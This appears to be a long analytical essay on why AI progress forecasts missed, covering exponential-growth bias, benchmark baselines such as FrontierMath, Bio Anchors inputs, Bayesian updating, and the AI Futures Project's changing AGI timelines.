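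Outside the tests, most forecasters expected AI to have little effect on total output or employment by late 2026, and Todd found that they were right. The forecasts that failed had predicted large effects. One commentator on jessicata's list predicted that an AI agent called Manus would replace half of all white-collar jobs after six more months of improvement, which didn't happen. *AI 2027* was more accurate about adoption because it predicted less of it. It said that personal-assistant agents in 2025 would impress in demonstrations but struggle to find users, and Lifland and Kokotajlo judge that they did struggle.

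AI usually progressed faster than forecast in mathematics and long software tasks, while promises that machines would soon work without people were usually premature. Part of the difference comes from who made the forecasts, because many of the slow ones came from surveys and tournaments and many of the fast ones from company leaders. A forecast of real-world use could also be too slow, as when Brooks, a sceptic, expected a service like Waymo's eight years later than it arrived, at least by a passenger's definition.

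SWE-bench is an exception to the pattern among tests, since AI scored lower on it in 2025 than both *AI 2027* and the forecasters AI Digest surveyed had expected. Revenue, which reflects use, is a more important exception. It was slightly higher than even *AI 2027* predicted, though that forecast was too fast on most other measures, and far higher than most forecasters expected. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, was bringing in more than $500 million a year by September 2025, after its use had grown more than tenfold in three months. Customers will evidently pay for agents that still need supervision. Anyone who had concluded from driverless cars that AI products always spread slowly would not have expected this growth.

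## Finding out why a forecast missed

Wilbur Wright was pessimistic about flight in 1901, partly because the published lift figures he used were too high. Within months, he and his brother had replaced them with their own measurements. A friend who kept adjusting all of Wilbur's later forecasts for pessimism would have been correcting for an error Wilbur no longer made.

A past miss is relevant to the next forecast only if its cause is still present. Some AI forecasts have been too early and others too late, so moving every date earlier would make some of them less accurate. A useful diagnosis names a cause that readers can look for in advance, and Clarke's categories of "failure of nerve" and "failure of imagination" don't help much with that.

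### Mistaking a curve for a straight line

In experiments published in 1975, the psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria showed people a series of exponentially growing numbers and asked them to continue it by intuition. The guesses were far too low. *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points* (Wagenaar and Timmers, 1978) restates the result as a formula. If the series grows by a factor of e^b at each step, people continue it as if the factor were αe^(βb), where α is about 1 and β is typically below 0.2.

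A quantity that doubles at every step will be 2⁵ = 32 times larger after five steps. Someone with α = 1 and β = 0.2 expects it to grow by a factor of only 2^0.2 ≈ 1.15 at each step, so he expects it to be only twice as large after five steps. He applies the same factor at every step, but it is too small. The title of the 1978 paper indicates that showing people more of the series doesn't help.

People also underestimate exponential growth when they care about the answer. In March 2020, Lammers, Crusius and Gast asked Americans to estimate the number of coronavirus cases on each of the past five days (*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, 2020). They guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and so underestimated the growth by 45.7%. *Intuition and exponential growth* describes another experiment,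 in which people heard that cases were growing by 26% a day and estimated how many there would be later. Their median answer was 15,000, and the correct answer was 999,253.

Knowing about the bias does little to prevent it. *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* reports that 83% of participants who worked with daily growth rates, and 91% of those who worked with doubling times, thought others would guess too low. As a group, the participants still guessed too low themselves.

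Changing how the numbers are presented works better. The median guess rose from 15,000 to 256,000 when people heard that cases doubled every three days instead of growing by 26% a day, which is almost the same rate. Lammers and colleagues found that people who estimated a two-week total in five steps of three days gave final figures 173% higher than people who jumped straight to the end. Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, found that the error shrinks considerably when the series goes down instead of up, though even then only about a quarter of their subjects got the numbers right. A chart of AI's falling failure rate may therefore mislead people less than a chart of its rising time horizon.

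This cause persists, so if it produced someone's last miss, it will probably make their next forecast too slow as well. We can recognise it when the quantity has been doubling at a steady pace and the forecasts fall further behind the longer they run. It explains why the public is surprised, and why experts are surprised when they give a number without calculating it. It doesn't explain well why analysts who fit trends on a logarithmic scale miss.

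### An example with test scores

Scores can't grow exponentially for long, because they stop at 100%. They tend to follow an S-curve, slow at the bottom, steep in the middle and slow again near the top. Converting scores to log odds, ln(p/(1−p)), turns such a curve into a straight line. A rise from 2% to 4% adds 0.71 to the log odds, nearly as much as a rise from 10% to 20% (0.81) and far more than a rise from 10% to 12% (0.20). Todd admits that he hadn't fully appreciated this in early 2025, and that it helped make his forecasts too slow.

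The record on FrontierMath, the set of very hard mathematics problems, rose from 2% at the end of 2024 to 40.7% at the end of 2025. To project it nine months further:

1. Convert both scores to log odds, −3.89 and −0.38. The gain is 3.52 in a year.
2. Add three-quarters of that gain to the later figure: −0.38 + 2.64 = 2.26.
3. Convert back: 1/(1 + e^(−2.26)) ≈ 0.91.

The method gives 91% for September 2026, while a straight line through the same two scores gives about 70%. Todd reports a record of 94% for that month.

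The projection depends heavily on the first score, however. In December 2024 OpenAI announced its o3 model with a score of about 24%. If we start from that figure, the yearly gain in log odds is only 0.78, and the projection falls to 55%. Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, found an intermediate score of about 10% when it tested the version of o3 that OpenAI released in April (Gülen, 2025, *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”*).

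| Score used for the end of 2024 | Log-odds projection for September 2026 | Straight-line projection |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (record before o3) | 91% | 70% |
| 10% (Epoch AI's test of the released o3) | 73% | 64% |
| 24% (OpenAI's announcement) | 55% | 53% |

Switching from a line to a curve changes the forecast by 2 to 21 points, while switching the baseline changes the curve's forecast by 36 points. The baseline therefore matters at least as much as the curve, and a forecaster who understands exponential growth can still be far off if she starts from the wrong number. The AI Digest forecasters had the same problem with revenue, where their starting figure was four months old.

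The test also changed. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced a second version of FrontierMath in June 2026, after an audit found errors in 42% of the original problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that 123 problems in the main set were corrected and five were removed. Scores rose for every model. The 2% and 40.7% scores come from the old version, while the 94% almost certainly comes from the new one, so the rise in 2026 looks larger than it was.

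On the repaired test alone, Epoch AI's pages *o3* and *GPT-5.2* give 15% for o1, from December 2024, and 67% for GPT-5.2, from December 2025. That is a gain of 2.44 in log odds in a year. Continuing at that rate gives 87% for June 2026, which is what Anthropic's Fable 5 scored that month, and 93% for September. A straight-line projection gives an impossible 106% for September. Starting from o3's 33% on the repaired test instead of o1's 15%, the log-odds method still gives 85% for September. The method is therefore more accurate on the repaired test than on the old one, and the choice of baseline matters less.

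The faults also limited how high a model could score on the old test. Of its 300 main problems, about 57% had no known error. GPT-5.2 solves 67% of the repaired set, and 67% of 57% is 38%, close to the recorded score of 40.7%. That is roughly what we would expect if models had lost the points on nearly every faulty problem. The median expert on the forecasting panel expected a score of 75% by 2030, which might have been impossible for any model on the old version.

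Faulty tests are common enough to be a separate cause of surprise. Sous (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had specialists check six physics benchmarks, including the reference answers. Most of the reviewed answers that had been marked wrong were marked that way because of faulty questions, reference answers or grading. After corrections, one model's average score rose from 47.3% to 78.7% on one benchmark and from 61.0% to 87.2% on another, though the corrected scores leave out the questions that the specialists rejected. A forecast based on the published scores would have started far too low. Physicists who used the models at work had sometimes already found them better than their scores suggested, and a mismatch like that is a sign that the test may be faulty.

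Benchmark scores don't always follow the log-odds curve, so a forecaster who relies on its steep part can overshoot. Some forecasters predicting SWE-bench Verified scores for AI Digest noted that the record was 72% and that scores usually approach the maximum quickly from there. The median forecast was 88%, but the result was 80.9%. Epoch AI looked for a good explanation but didn't find one. Only 5 to 10% of the questions seem to be faulty, and the models it has tested have together solved 87% of the benchmark.

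### Dates that keep their distance

Charles Platt observed that whenever people forecast transformative AI, they put it about 30 years away. Alexander calls this Platt's law. The number is convenient for the same reasons as the 20 years that Armstrong and Sotala found, and Alexander adds that nobody asks which current research will lead to something so far away.

We can measure the tendency by dividing the change in a forecast date by the time between the two forecasts. Someone who keeps the same date scores 0, and someone who always answers "30 years from now" scores 1. In the six years between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, researchers moved the median milestone three years later, for a score of 0.5. I. J. Good moved his date 15 years later over 11 years, for a score of 1.4, which means he expected a longer wait for machine intelligence in his second forecast than in his first.

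Some forecasts moved a long way in the other direction, which the median doesn't show. Researchers moved their forecast for AI proving publishable theorems 29 years earlier, the Putnam exam 24 years earlier and a best-selling novel 14 years earlier. These were the three milestones they had put furthest away in 2016, so respondents seem to have abandoned their most extreme dates while still placing the other milestones about as many years away as before.

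This habit can make forecast dates too early for decades and then too late as the event approaches. A researcher who always answers "six years" is too optimistic about a task that will take 20 and too pessimistic about one that is months away. Anyone who pushed their dates back in 2022 because AI researchers had promised too much in the 1960s would have made a forecast that was already too late even less accurate.

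A forecast date can keep receding even when the forecaster is careful. If she believes that a breakthrough has a 2.3% chance of happening each year, however long people have already waited, her median is 30 years away, since 0.977³⁰ is about 0.5. After a year without the breakthrough, her median will still be 30 years away, and she will have been consistent. Readers can tell her from someone who is just repeating a comfortable number by asking what would make her bring the date forward, and checking whether she did so when it happened.

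### One weak input in a careful model

In her 2020 report, known as Bio Anchors, Ajeya Cotra used comparisons with the brain and with evolution to estimate how many calculations it would take to train a human-level AI. She then estimated how fast the available computing power was growing and how fast better algorithms were making each calculation more effective. Multiplying these two growth rates gives the growth in effective computing, which determines when there will be enough to train such an AI. Her estimates gave a central date in the 2050s.

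Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares her inputs with later figures from Epoch AI:

| Growth per year | Bio Anchors | Epoch AI's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3× | 3.0× |
| Computing used for training | about 2.8× (implied) | 3.6× |
| Effective computing | 3.6× | 10.7× |

Small differences in the yearly growth rate matter when the gap is this large. If the gap to human-level AI is 12 orders of magnitude, growth of 3.6× a year closes it in about 22 years, and growth of 10.7× a year closes it in about 12 years.

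Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on one paper, which measured how much less computing programs needed each year to match a 2012 image classifier. The requirement had halved about every 16 months, or improved 1.7× a year. She then reduced the rate because she thought researchers would find it harder to improve a broadly capable AI than a score on a narrow test. Later research found that progress had instead been slower on the image task, because it was easy and researchers had already found the best improvements, while the hard tasks at the frontier still had plenty of room for improvement.

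On a logarithmic scale, the unsuitable image task accounts for roughly half of the shortfall, Cotra's own reduction for roughly a quarter, and underestimated growth in computing for the rest. All three errors were in the same direction, so they didn't offset one another.

Cotra had warned her readers about this input, writing that she had "spent the least time thinking about algorithmic progress". At least one critic, who writes as Nostalgebraist, noticed the warning. But the model used a single value for each growth rate instead of a range, as Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research pointed out, and that made its answer look more certain than it was. The model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the ones many forecasters now consider most likely.

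In 2025 John Crox put Epoch AI's figures into a later version of the model, by Tom Davidson, and its date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030. Astral Codex Ten treats this as a success for the method because 2030 matches current opinion. That is weaker evidence than a correct forecast, and we don't know yet whether this one is correct. The inputs can already be checked, and they show that Cotra was right about the general mechanism but wrong about its speed. Rerunning the model with the corrected figures removes the known cause of the miss, so the old miss is no reason to move the new date even earlier.

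An input can also be right when someone measures it but change later. Epoch AI found that progress on its index of overall capability sped up by about 90% in April 2024. It also found that the best scores have risen by 14 points a year since that September, when the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, came out. Other models gained 6 points a year. Todd says that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast a point halfway between the slower and faster trends. That was sensible given the evidence he had, and he stopped once another year of data had settled the question. Misses of this kind begin at a particular date, and earlier forecasts made by the same method look fine.

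### A wrong theory of what the task needs

Hofstadter thought chess needed general intelligence, and people still base forecasts on theories of that kind. Todd gave AI such low odds of solving a Millennium Prize problem partly because he expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. If he was wrong about the gap, he had reason to revisit his dates for original work in other subjects as well as mathematics.

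A forecast can also miss because forecasters overlook part of a definition. AI Digest's forecasters gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' biological and similar risks to "high" in 2025. Many of them argued that models couldn't devise a truly novel threat, and Epoch AI thinks they were right about that. But under OpenAI's definition, a model also qualified if it could give people with only basic training meaningful help in creating a known kind of threat. The models met that condition, and OpenAI raised the rating.

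The sign of a wrong theory is that the forecaster can name an ingredient she believes machines lack, and several of her predicted dates depend on it. It helps to ask what a machine without that ingredient would be unable to do, then check whether one has done it.

A forecaster can also have the right theory and still see nothing happen for years, because many tasks reward only complete success. Suppose a task has ten steps, a model must get all of them right, and its error rate on each step halves every year:

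| Year | Error rate per step | Chance of completing all ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 20% | 11% |
| 3 | 10% | 35% |
| 4 | 5% | 60% |
| 5 | 2.5% | 78% |

In the first year the model gets most of the steps right but completes very few tasks. Two years later it completes a third of them, and someone who tracked only completed tasks would report a sudden leap.

Researchers argued about this in 2022 and 2023. Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which small language models did no better than chance while much larger ones did well. They called these abilities emergent, meaning that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the smaller models. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the scoring produced most of the jumps. Many tasks gave credit only if every character of the answer was right, which works like the ten steps above. When Schaeffer's team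 used measures that gave partial credit, the improvement usually looked smooth.

In 2024, however, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found that models did no better than chance at some tasks until their error in predicting text fell below a certain level, and then improved. This pattern appeared even with smoother scoring. The choice of scoring method probably explains many of the jumps, but not all of them.

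Whether a jump is "real" in the sense of that debate hardly matters for a warning about surprise. An employer who needs all ten steps gets nothing useful in the first year and a good deal in the fourth, even if the underlying progress was smooth. But the debate does suggest a practical check, which is to examine how a system fails when it scores zero. If it gets further through the task every year, the zero is not a reason to expect that it will keep failing.

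### What forecasters couldn't see, or had reason not to say

Companies know about their models before anyone else does. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, the month the researcher survey closed, and released it seven months later, so nobody outside the company and its partners could have taken it into account.

The AI Digest survey came close to an experiment on how unpublished results affect forecasts, because its FrontierMath forecasts went from too low to slightly too high after OpenAI announced o3. Unpublished results will continue to cause misses as long as companies hold back their best models, so outsiders should assume that the best results achieved are somewhat ahead of the best published ones.

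Forecasters can also be too suspicious of companies. Some expected low published scores on Cybench, a hacking benchmark, because they thought companies would avoid reporting results that made their models look dangerous. The companies reported high scores anyway, and that mistaken assumption was one reason the median forecast was too low.

Concern for reputation is a harder cause to demonstrate. Alexander suggests that researchers choose answers that show support for their field without making them seem unrealistic. A scientist who wrongly promises human-level AI in five years is more likely to be remembered for the mistake than one who wrongly says 50 years, as many others do. This explanation is plausible, and the embarrassments of the 1960s gave researchers a reason to be cautious.

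The evidence that fear of ridicule made experts too cautious is mixed at best. If it did, their public predictions should be later than their answers to surveys, which don't attach names to dates, but AI Impacts found that the public ones were about a decade earlier. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had incentives for accuracy, and they underestimated AI more than the experts did. Habitual professional caution may have contributed to some misses, but other causes have to explain most of them. The best sign that fear of ridicule affected a forecast would be the same person giving a later date on stage than in private or in a bet.

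### Why other forecasts were too fast

People underestimate how long their own projects will take even when they know that similar projects ran late. Psychologists call this the planning fallacy. In a 1994 study, Roger Buehler and colleagues asked psychology students when they would finish their theses. On average the students predicted 33.9 days and took 55.5. Their average prediction for if everything went as badly as possible was 48.6 days, which was still too short.

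The students took about 1.6 times as long as they predicted. Todd estimates that events are moving at 70 to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, so they are taking 1.1 to 1.4 times as long as the scenario predicted. His rule for company leaders allows for up to 3 times as long. The planning fallacy applies better to the leaders than to the scenario, because it concerns people's plans for their own work, and outside observers tend to be less optimistic. A forecaster can correct for it by checking how far the same organisation's earlier projects overran and lengthening the new timeline by the same factor.

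Many forecasts of fast change also skip the steps between a machine being able to do something and people widely using it. Hinton's remark about radiologists went straight from machines reading images to the end of the profession. Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who observed that models become more impressive at the rate people with short timelines predict, but more useful at the slower rate people with long timelines predict. Epoch AI thinks forecasters do worse on real-world effects partly because they have less good data to extrapolate from. But revenue grew faster than either group expected, so forecasters shouldn't automatically allow for slow adoption either. That correction applies when a forecast predicts a social change from a test score without mentioning regulators, rare failures or the people who would have to reorganise their work.

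A commercial motive can distort both a forecast and the baseline it starts from. OpenAI presented o3 with a score of about 25% on FrontierMath, but the released version got about 10%. The company said it had tuned the released model for speed, which may well be true, but for four months customers and forecasters had seen only the higher score. Still, nearly everyone who knows much about AI products has an interest in selling them, so a speaker's record of keeping promises is a better guide than motive alone. Waymo had the same motive as Tesla but kept far more of its promises.

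Several of these causes can be behind a single miss, and they call for different corrections:

| Cause | Sign | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Straight-line thinking | Steady doubling, with forecasts falling further behind each year | Use doubling times and estimate in steps |
| Old or faulty baseline | Users rate the system far above its score, or the test has changed | Recalculate from several baselines on one version of the test |
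| Receding date | The distance stays the same whatever happens | Ask what would bring the date forward |
| One weak input | A little-studied number drives the result | Replace the single value with a range |
| Change of pace | Misses begin at a particular date | Give the new trend more weight as data accumulate |
| Wrong theory of the task | Several dates depend on one missing ingredient | Revise all of those dates |
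| Threshold | Scores of zero, but better failures every year | Measure partial success |
| Hidden information | Records jump on announcement days | Assume the best unreleased system is somewhat ahead |
| Reward for caution | Later dates in public than in private | Use anonymous or scored forecasts |
| Planning fallacy | The forecaster is predicting her own project | Stretch the date by her past delays |
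| Neglect of deployment | A leap from test scores to social change | Forecast ability and use separately |
| Commercial motive | Bold dates from a seller who has missed earlier ones | Check past promises and use independent tests |

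## Working out how far a surprise should change a forecast

Forecasters can fix a model that missed by correcting the cause of the miss, but most people who hear a warning have no model, only a rough opinion about when advanced AI will arrive. When they learn that AI did something years earlier than expected, they can use Bayes' rule to work out how much to change that opinion, if they can say how likely the event was under each of the views they are comparing.

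### Bayes' rule in odds

If fast progress is three times as likely as slow progress, the odds are 3 to 1. If there are no other possibilities, the probability of fast progress is 3/(3 + 1) = 75%. In this form, Bayes' rule is a single multiplication:

new odds = old odds × Bayes factor

The Bayes factor is the probability of an observation under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another. Suppose a listener thinks fast and slow progress are equally likely, and then a program passes a hard engineering exam. If a pass had a 60% chance under fast progress and a 20% chance under slow progress, the factor is 3, and her odds of fast progress go from 1:1 to 3:1. A second, independent result with the same factor would raise those odds to 9:1, a probability of 90%.

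The exam result should change her odds only to the extent that one hypothesis gave it a higher probability than the other, however surprised she feels. If both had given it a 1% chance, the result would astonish her, but the Bayes factor would be 1 and her odds should stay the same.

### The 2022 tournament as a worked example

In the 2022 forecasting tournament, experts gave higher probabilities than superforecasters did to four AI results that later occurred. We can treat the two groups' views as rival hypotheses and calculate a Bayes factor from each pair of percentages in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

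| Result | Experts ÷ superforecasters | Bayes factor | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4 ÷ 9.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 25.0 ÷ 7.2 | 3.5 | 8.0 |
| QuALITY | 43.5 ÷ 20.1 | 2.2 | 17 |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6 ÷ 2.3 | 3.7 | 65 |

Someone who started with even odds and treated the four results as independent would end at 65 to 1 in favour of the experts' view. But if better language models fully explained all four, both groups should have expected the other three results after seeing the first. The factors for those three would then shrink to about 1, and the total would be only the factor for a single result, between 2 and 4.

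| Assumption | Bayes factor | An even prior becomes | A prior of 20% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four independent results | 65 | 98% | 94% |
| Two causes, one for mathematics and one for the other tests | 13 | 93% | 76% |
| One cause | 2.2 to 3.7 | 68 to 79% | 35 to 48% |

The middle row multiplies the Olympiad factor by the MMLU factor. We can't tell from the forecasts which row is right, and a sceptic who starts at 20% could end up nearly convinced or still undecided, depending on which row she uses.

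A group's average forecast is also a rough hypothesis, because it may be a view that nobody held. Suppose half the experts had given the MATH result a 40% chance and the other half 2.8%, which averages 21.4%. Once the result came in, Bayes' rule would give the first half 93% of the weight. The "experts' view" of the next question would then be almost entirely that half's view rather than the group's original average. Similarly, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* argues that forecasters in the AI Digest survey had little reason as a group to change their minds after a small overshoot, but that individuals did, since they had started from different beliefs.

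A Bayes factor also compares only the hypotheses that someone has named. If the four results were independent, an imaginary forecaster who had given each a 60% chance would beat the experts by about 65 to 1, roughly the margin by which the experts beat the superforecasters. So the tournament shows that the experts' view of AI was better than the superforecasters', but not that it was good. We shouldn't simply adopt the imaginary forecaster's view, because anyone can invent it after the event. It should have a low prior until someone has used it to predict something in advance.

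### When to move a forecast and when to widen it

With three hypotheses, a forecaster still multiplies the probability of each by how likely the observation would be if that hypothesis were true, then divides each result by their total so that the probabilities add up to 100%.

Suppose a forecaster considers three scenarios for human-level AI. In the fast one it arrives in 2030, in the medium one in 2040 and in the slow one in 2050. She gives them 25%, 50% and 25%, so her average date is 2040. She might then learn one of two things:

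- **An early pass.** AI passes the engineering exam five years before her median date. The fast scenario made this likely and the slow one made it unlikely.
- **An uneven year.** AI proves publishable theorems long before she expected, while household robots fall further behind. Her medium scenario assumed that abilities would advance together. The fast scenario allowed for a lopsided start in which AI masters desk work first and then helps design the robots. The slow one allowed for it too, because in that scenario tasks with checkable answers are a poor guide to everything else.

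| Scenario | Before | Chance of an early pass | After an early pass | Chance of an uneven year | After an uneven year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast (2030) | 25% | 60% | 50% | 40% | 40% |
| Medium (2040) | 50% | 25% | 42% | 10% | 20% |
| Slow (2050) | 25% | 10% | 8% | 40% | 40% |
| Average date | 2040 | | 2036 | | 2040 |

The early pass moves her average date four years earlier. The uneven year surprises her more, because she had given it a 25% chance overall and the early pass 30%, but it only widens her forecast and leaves the average date unchanged. She should move the average date earlier when an event was more likely under the fast scenario than under the slow one, and widen the forecast when it was more likely under both the fast and slow scenarios than under the middle one.

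Widening a forecast still matters to anyone who worries about AI arriving early. After the uneven year, she puts the chance of human-level AI in 2030 at 40%, up from 25%, even though she doesn't expect it any sooner.

Some surprising results shouldn't change a forecast. Two forecasters can disagree about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) solely because they disagree about how much benchmarks measure, which Epoch AI calls a crucial difference between Eli Lifland and the AI start-up Mechanize. If both expected a benchmark score of 80%, a score of 80% can't settle their disagreement, even if it surprises everyone else.

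### Why a sound forecaster can't expect to move one way

Before the exam, the forecaster can work out how each outcome would change her forecast. An early pass, which she thinks is 30% likely, would raise her probability for the fast scenario to 50%. No early pass, which she thinks is 70% likely, would lower it to about 14.3%. The average of the two, weighted by their chances, is 0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 14.3% = 25%, the probability she started with.

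This always holds, and is often called conservation of expected evidence. If the average of her possible future probabilities were higher than her present one, she would already have reason to raise it. In *Predictable updating about AI risk*, Carlsmith (2023) applies the principle to people who grow more worried about AI each time a company releases a better model. If they expected the model to be that good, they should have been that worried beforehand.

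Carlsmith points out that the rule still allows the direction of a change to be quite predictable, as long as a small chance of a large move the other way balances it. Someone who is 99% sure who won an election should be 99% sure that the newspaper will make her slightly more confident. In one of his examples, a person thinks there is an 80% chance that a future model will be "scary smart". She would put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't, so today she should say 42%. She then has an 80% chance of going up by 8 points and a 20% chance of going down by 32.

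However, you can't consistently think that your probability is likely to rise by a large multiple. If you now give something a probability of *p*, the chance that you will ever give it at least *x* times *p* can't be more than 1/*x*. If you were at 10% and thought you had a 60% chance of later reaching 20%, your expected future probability would be at least 12%, so you shouldn't be at 10% now. Carlsmith applies this to the philosopher David Thorstad, who put the risk of an AI catastrophe at one in five million. To be consistent, Thorstad would have to be at least 99.99% sure that he would never see evidence that took him above 0.2%.

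We can use the limit to check a run of surprises. Suppose a forecaster's probability that AGI will exist by 2035 goes from 5% to 10%, then 20%, then 40%. When she said 5%, she should have thought there was at most a 1 in 8 chance of ever reaching 40%. One such record may come from an unusual run of evidence. If she has several on unrelated questions, her updates are probably too small, and she should make the next one larger. The check applies to the probability of an event by a fixed year, not to median dates, which can move later even when the forecaster is careful.

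A forecaster can have good reason to expect to be more worried later. Carlsmith credits the researcher Katja Grace with the example of a boat on a river. The passenger thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead, and a 10% chance that any waterfall is big enough to kill her, so her risk of death is 8%. She also knows that if there is no waterfall, she will pass a sign saying so after one mile. She will probably see no sign, and her estimate will then rise to 10%. Someone who expects AGI soon but thinks it will probably be safe is in a similar position. But the missing sign only justifies going from 8% to 10%. If she jumps to 50%, either she has learned something else or her 8% was wrong.

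Carlsmith thinks his own mistake was usually of that last kind. He knew that language models were improving and expected them to keep improving, yet he felt shocked when he used the new ones. In 2023 researchers published a study in which 25 artificial characters lived in a small simulated town and organised a Valentine's Day party. He felt more inclined to believe that we live in a simulation after reading it, even though almost nothing in it was new to him. A friend had told him months earlier that such characters were coming, and he hadn't doubted it.

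People who issue surprise-based warnings can make the same mistake. They may say they were shocked by something they would have called likely a year earlier. The event is then weak evidence, and the problem was their earlier estimate. Carlsmith generally trusts the later, closer view more, but allows for exceptions. For example, a nervous flyer knows that she will think a crash more likely once she is on the plane, but she shouldn't raise her estimate in advance to match.

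He also warns against staying close to an old estimate just to look consistent. Someone who once said 0.1% and now finds 10% reasonable shouldn't settle for 1%. The old estimate may have been bad, in which case it is better to say "oops" and adopt the new one.

### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

Few forecasters publish enough of their past views for anyone to check them this way. The AI Futures Project does, and its forecast dates moved later and then earlier between April 2025 and November 2026. In the table, AGI means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

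| Forecast made | Daniel Kokotajlo's median | Eli Lifland's median | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | |
| July and August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | Errors in their model; AI helping programmers less than they had assumed |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | New model, with less speed-up of research by AI |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 | Faster progress in coding |
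| November 2026 | 35–65% chance before 2028, across all authors | (same) | METR's report on Anthropic |

Measuring the first change in a forecast requires comparing the same statistic before and after. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) set the arrival of AGI in 2027 because they thought it the most likely year, but their medians were later. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* criticizes several newspapers for comparing that most likely year with a new median, which exaggerated the delay. Kokotajlo's median moved by about two and a half years.

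In 2025 it was reasonable to move forecast dates later, even though AI was progressing faster than its historical trend. Greenblatt calculated that time horizons were doubling about every 135 days that year, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 over the longer run. Someone who had expected the old trend to continue should have moved her dates earlier. Greenblatt had allowed for a much larger jump, so the same figures were a reason for him to move his dates later, and Kokotajlo broadly accepted his reasoning that August.

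By April 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland had changed direction. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) brought forward their dates for an "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. Kokotajlo's date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Much of the change came from new data, which shortened their estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5. Part of it came from Kokotajlo's judgement, as Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him enough to lower the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. On a steady trend with four-month doublings, that alone brings the date forward by about six months (log₂ 3 × 4 ≈ 6.3).

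Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) hardly changed their forecast dates in August 2026. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gave medians for an automated coder of November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead) and January 2030 (Lifland). Their ranges differed far more than their medians. Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance of arrival before January 2027 and a 90% chance before April 2030, while Lifland's dates for the same probabilities were June 2027 and October 2070.

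After METR published its report on Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues calculated that the report's estimates implied AI had caused a 1.7-fold speed-up. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. All the authors now think that an AI able to replace the best human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down.

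Suppose the team had been 90% sure of its model and had given 10% to an alternative that predicted faster progress. A 1.7-fold speed-up had a 4% chance under the model and, we suppose, a 40% chance under the alternative. Seeing that speed-up would cut the odds in favour of the model from 9:1 to 9 × 0.04/0.40 = 0.9:1, so the team's confidence in the model should fall from 90% to 47%.

But the team observed only a report of a speed-up. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's estimate is based on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Progress on that index since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gives 1.4. Because of Anthropic's redactions, outsiders can't check the estimate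 properly.

If a report like this had a 20% chance of appearing when the team's model was right, and a 50% chance under the alternative, the odds would fall only to 9 × 0.2/0.5 = 3.6 to 1. Trust in the model would be 78% instead of 47%. These inputs are invented, but the example shows how much allowing for measurement error can change the result.

Lifland and colleagues tried several ways of using the news to estimate when the superhuman researcher would arrive. One applies Bayes' rule almost literally. They ran their old model with many different settings and kept only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026. In those runs, the median arrival date was February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the date moved later, because the runs that remained were growing more slowly. The model had given such a large speed-up a very low probability,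 so this method relies on a small part of the model's range that nobody had tested. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Most of the methods start from figures about one company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they used independent data.

Lifland and colleagues also looked for what had gone wrong in their model but reached no strong conclusion. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) suggests a possible cause. It forecast full automation of coding three to five years later than the previous version had, largely because the team had lowered its estimate of how much AI would speed up research before coding was fully automated. A speed-up of that kind surprised them 11 months later.

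Kokotajlo and Lifland reversed direction once in this period, and their team headed its April update "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" One reversal isn't a fault and doesn't by itself show under-correction, but constant reversals would be a fault. A reader of Carlsmith's essay calculated that a sound forecaster at 20% has at most a 58% chance of rising to 30% and then returning to 20%, and less than a 0.5% chance of doing so ten times.

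November's jump is also within the limits. Lifland's August dates imply a somewhat under 20% chance of an automated coder by the end of 2027, and presumably a lower chance of a superhuman researcher, a harder milestone. He now gives the researcher more than 50%. In August, he should have thought there was at most a 40% chance of such a rise, so a single one doesn't show that he forecast badly.

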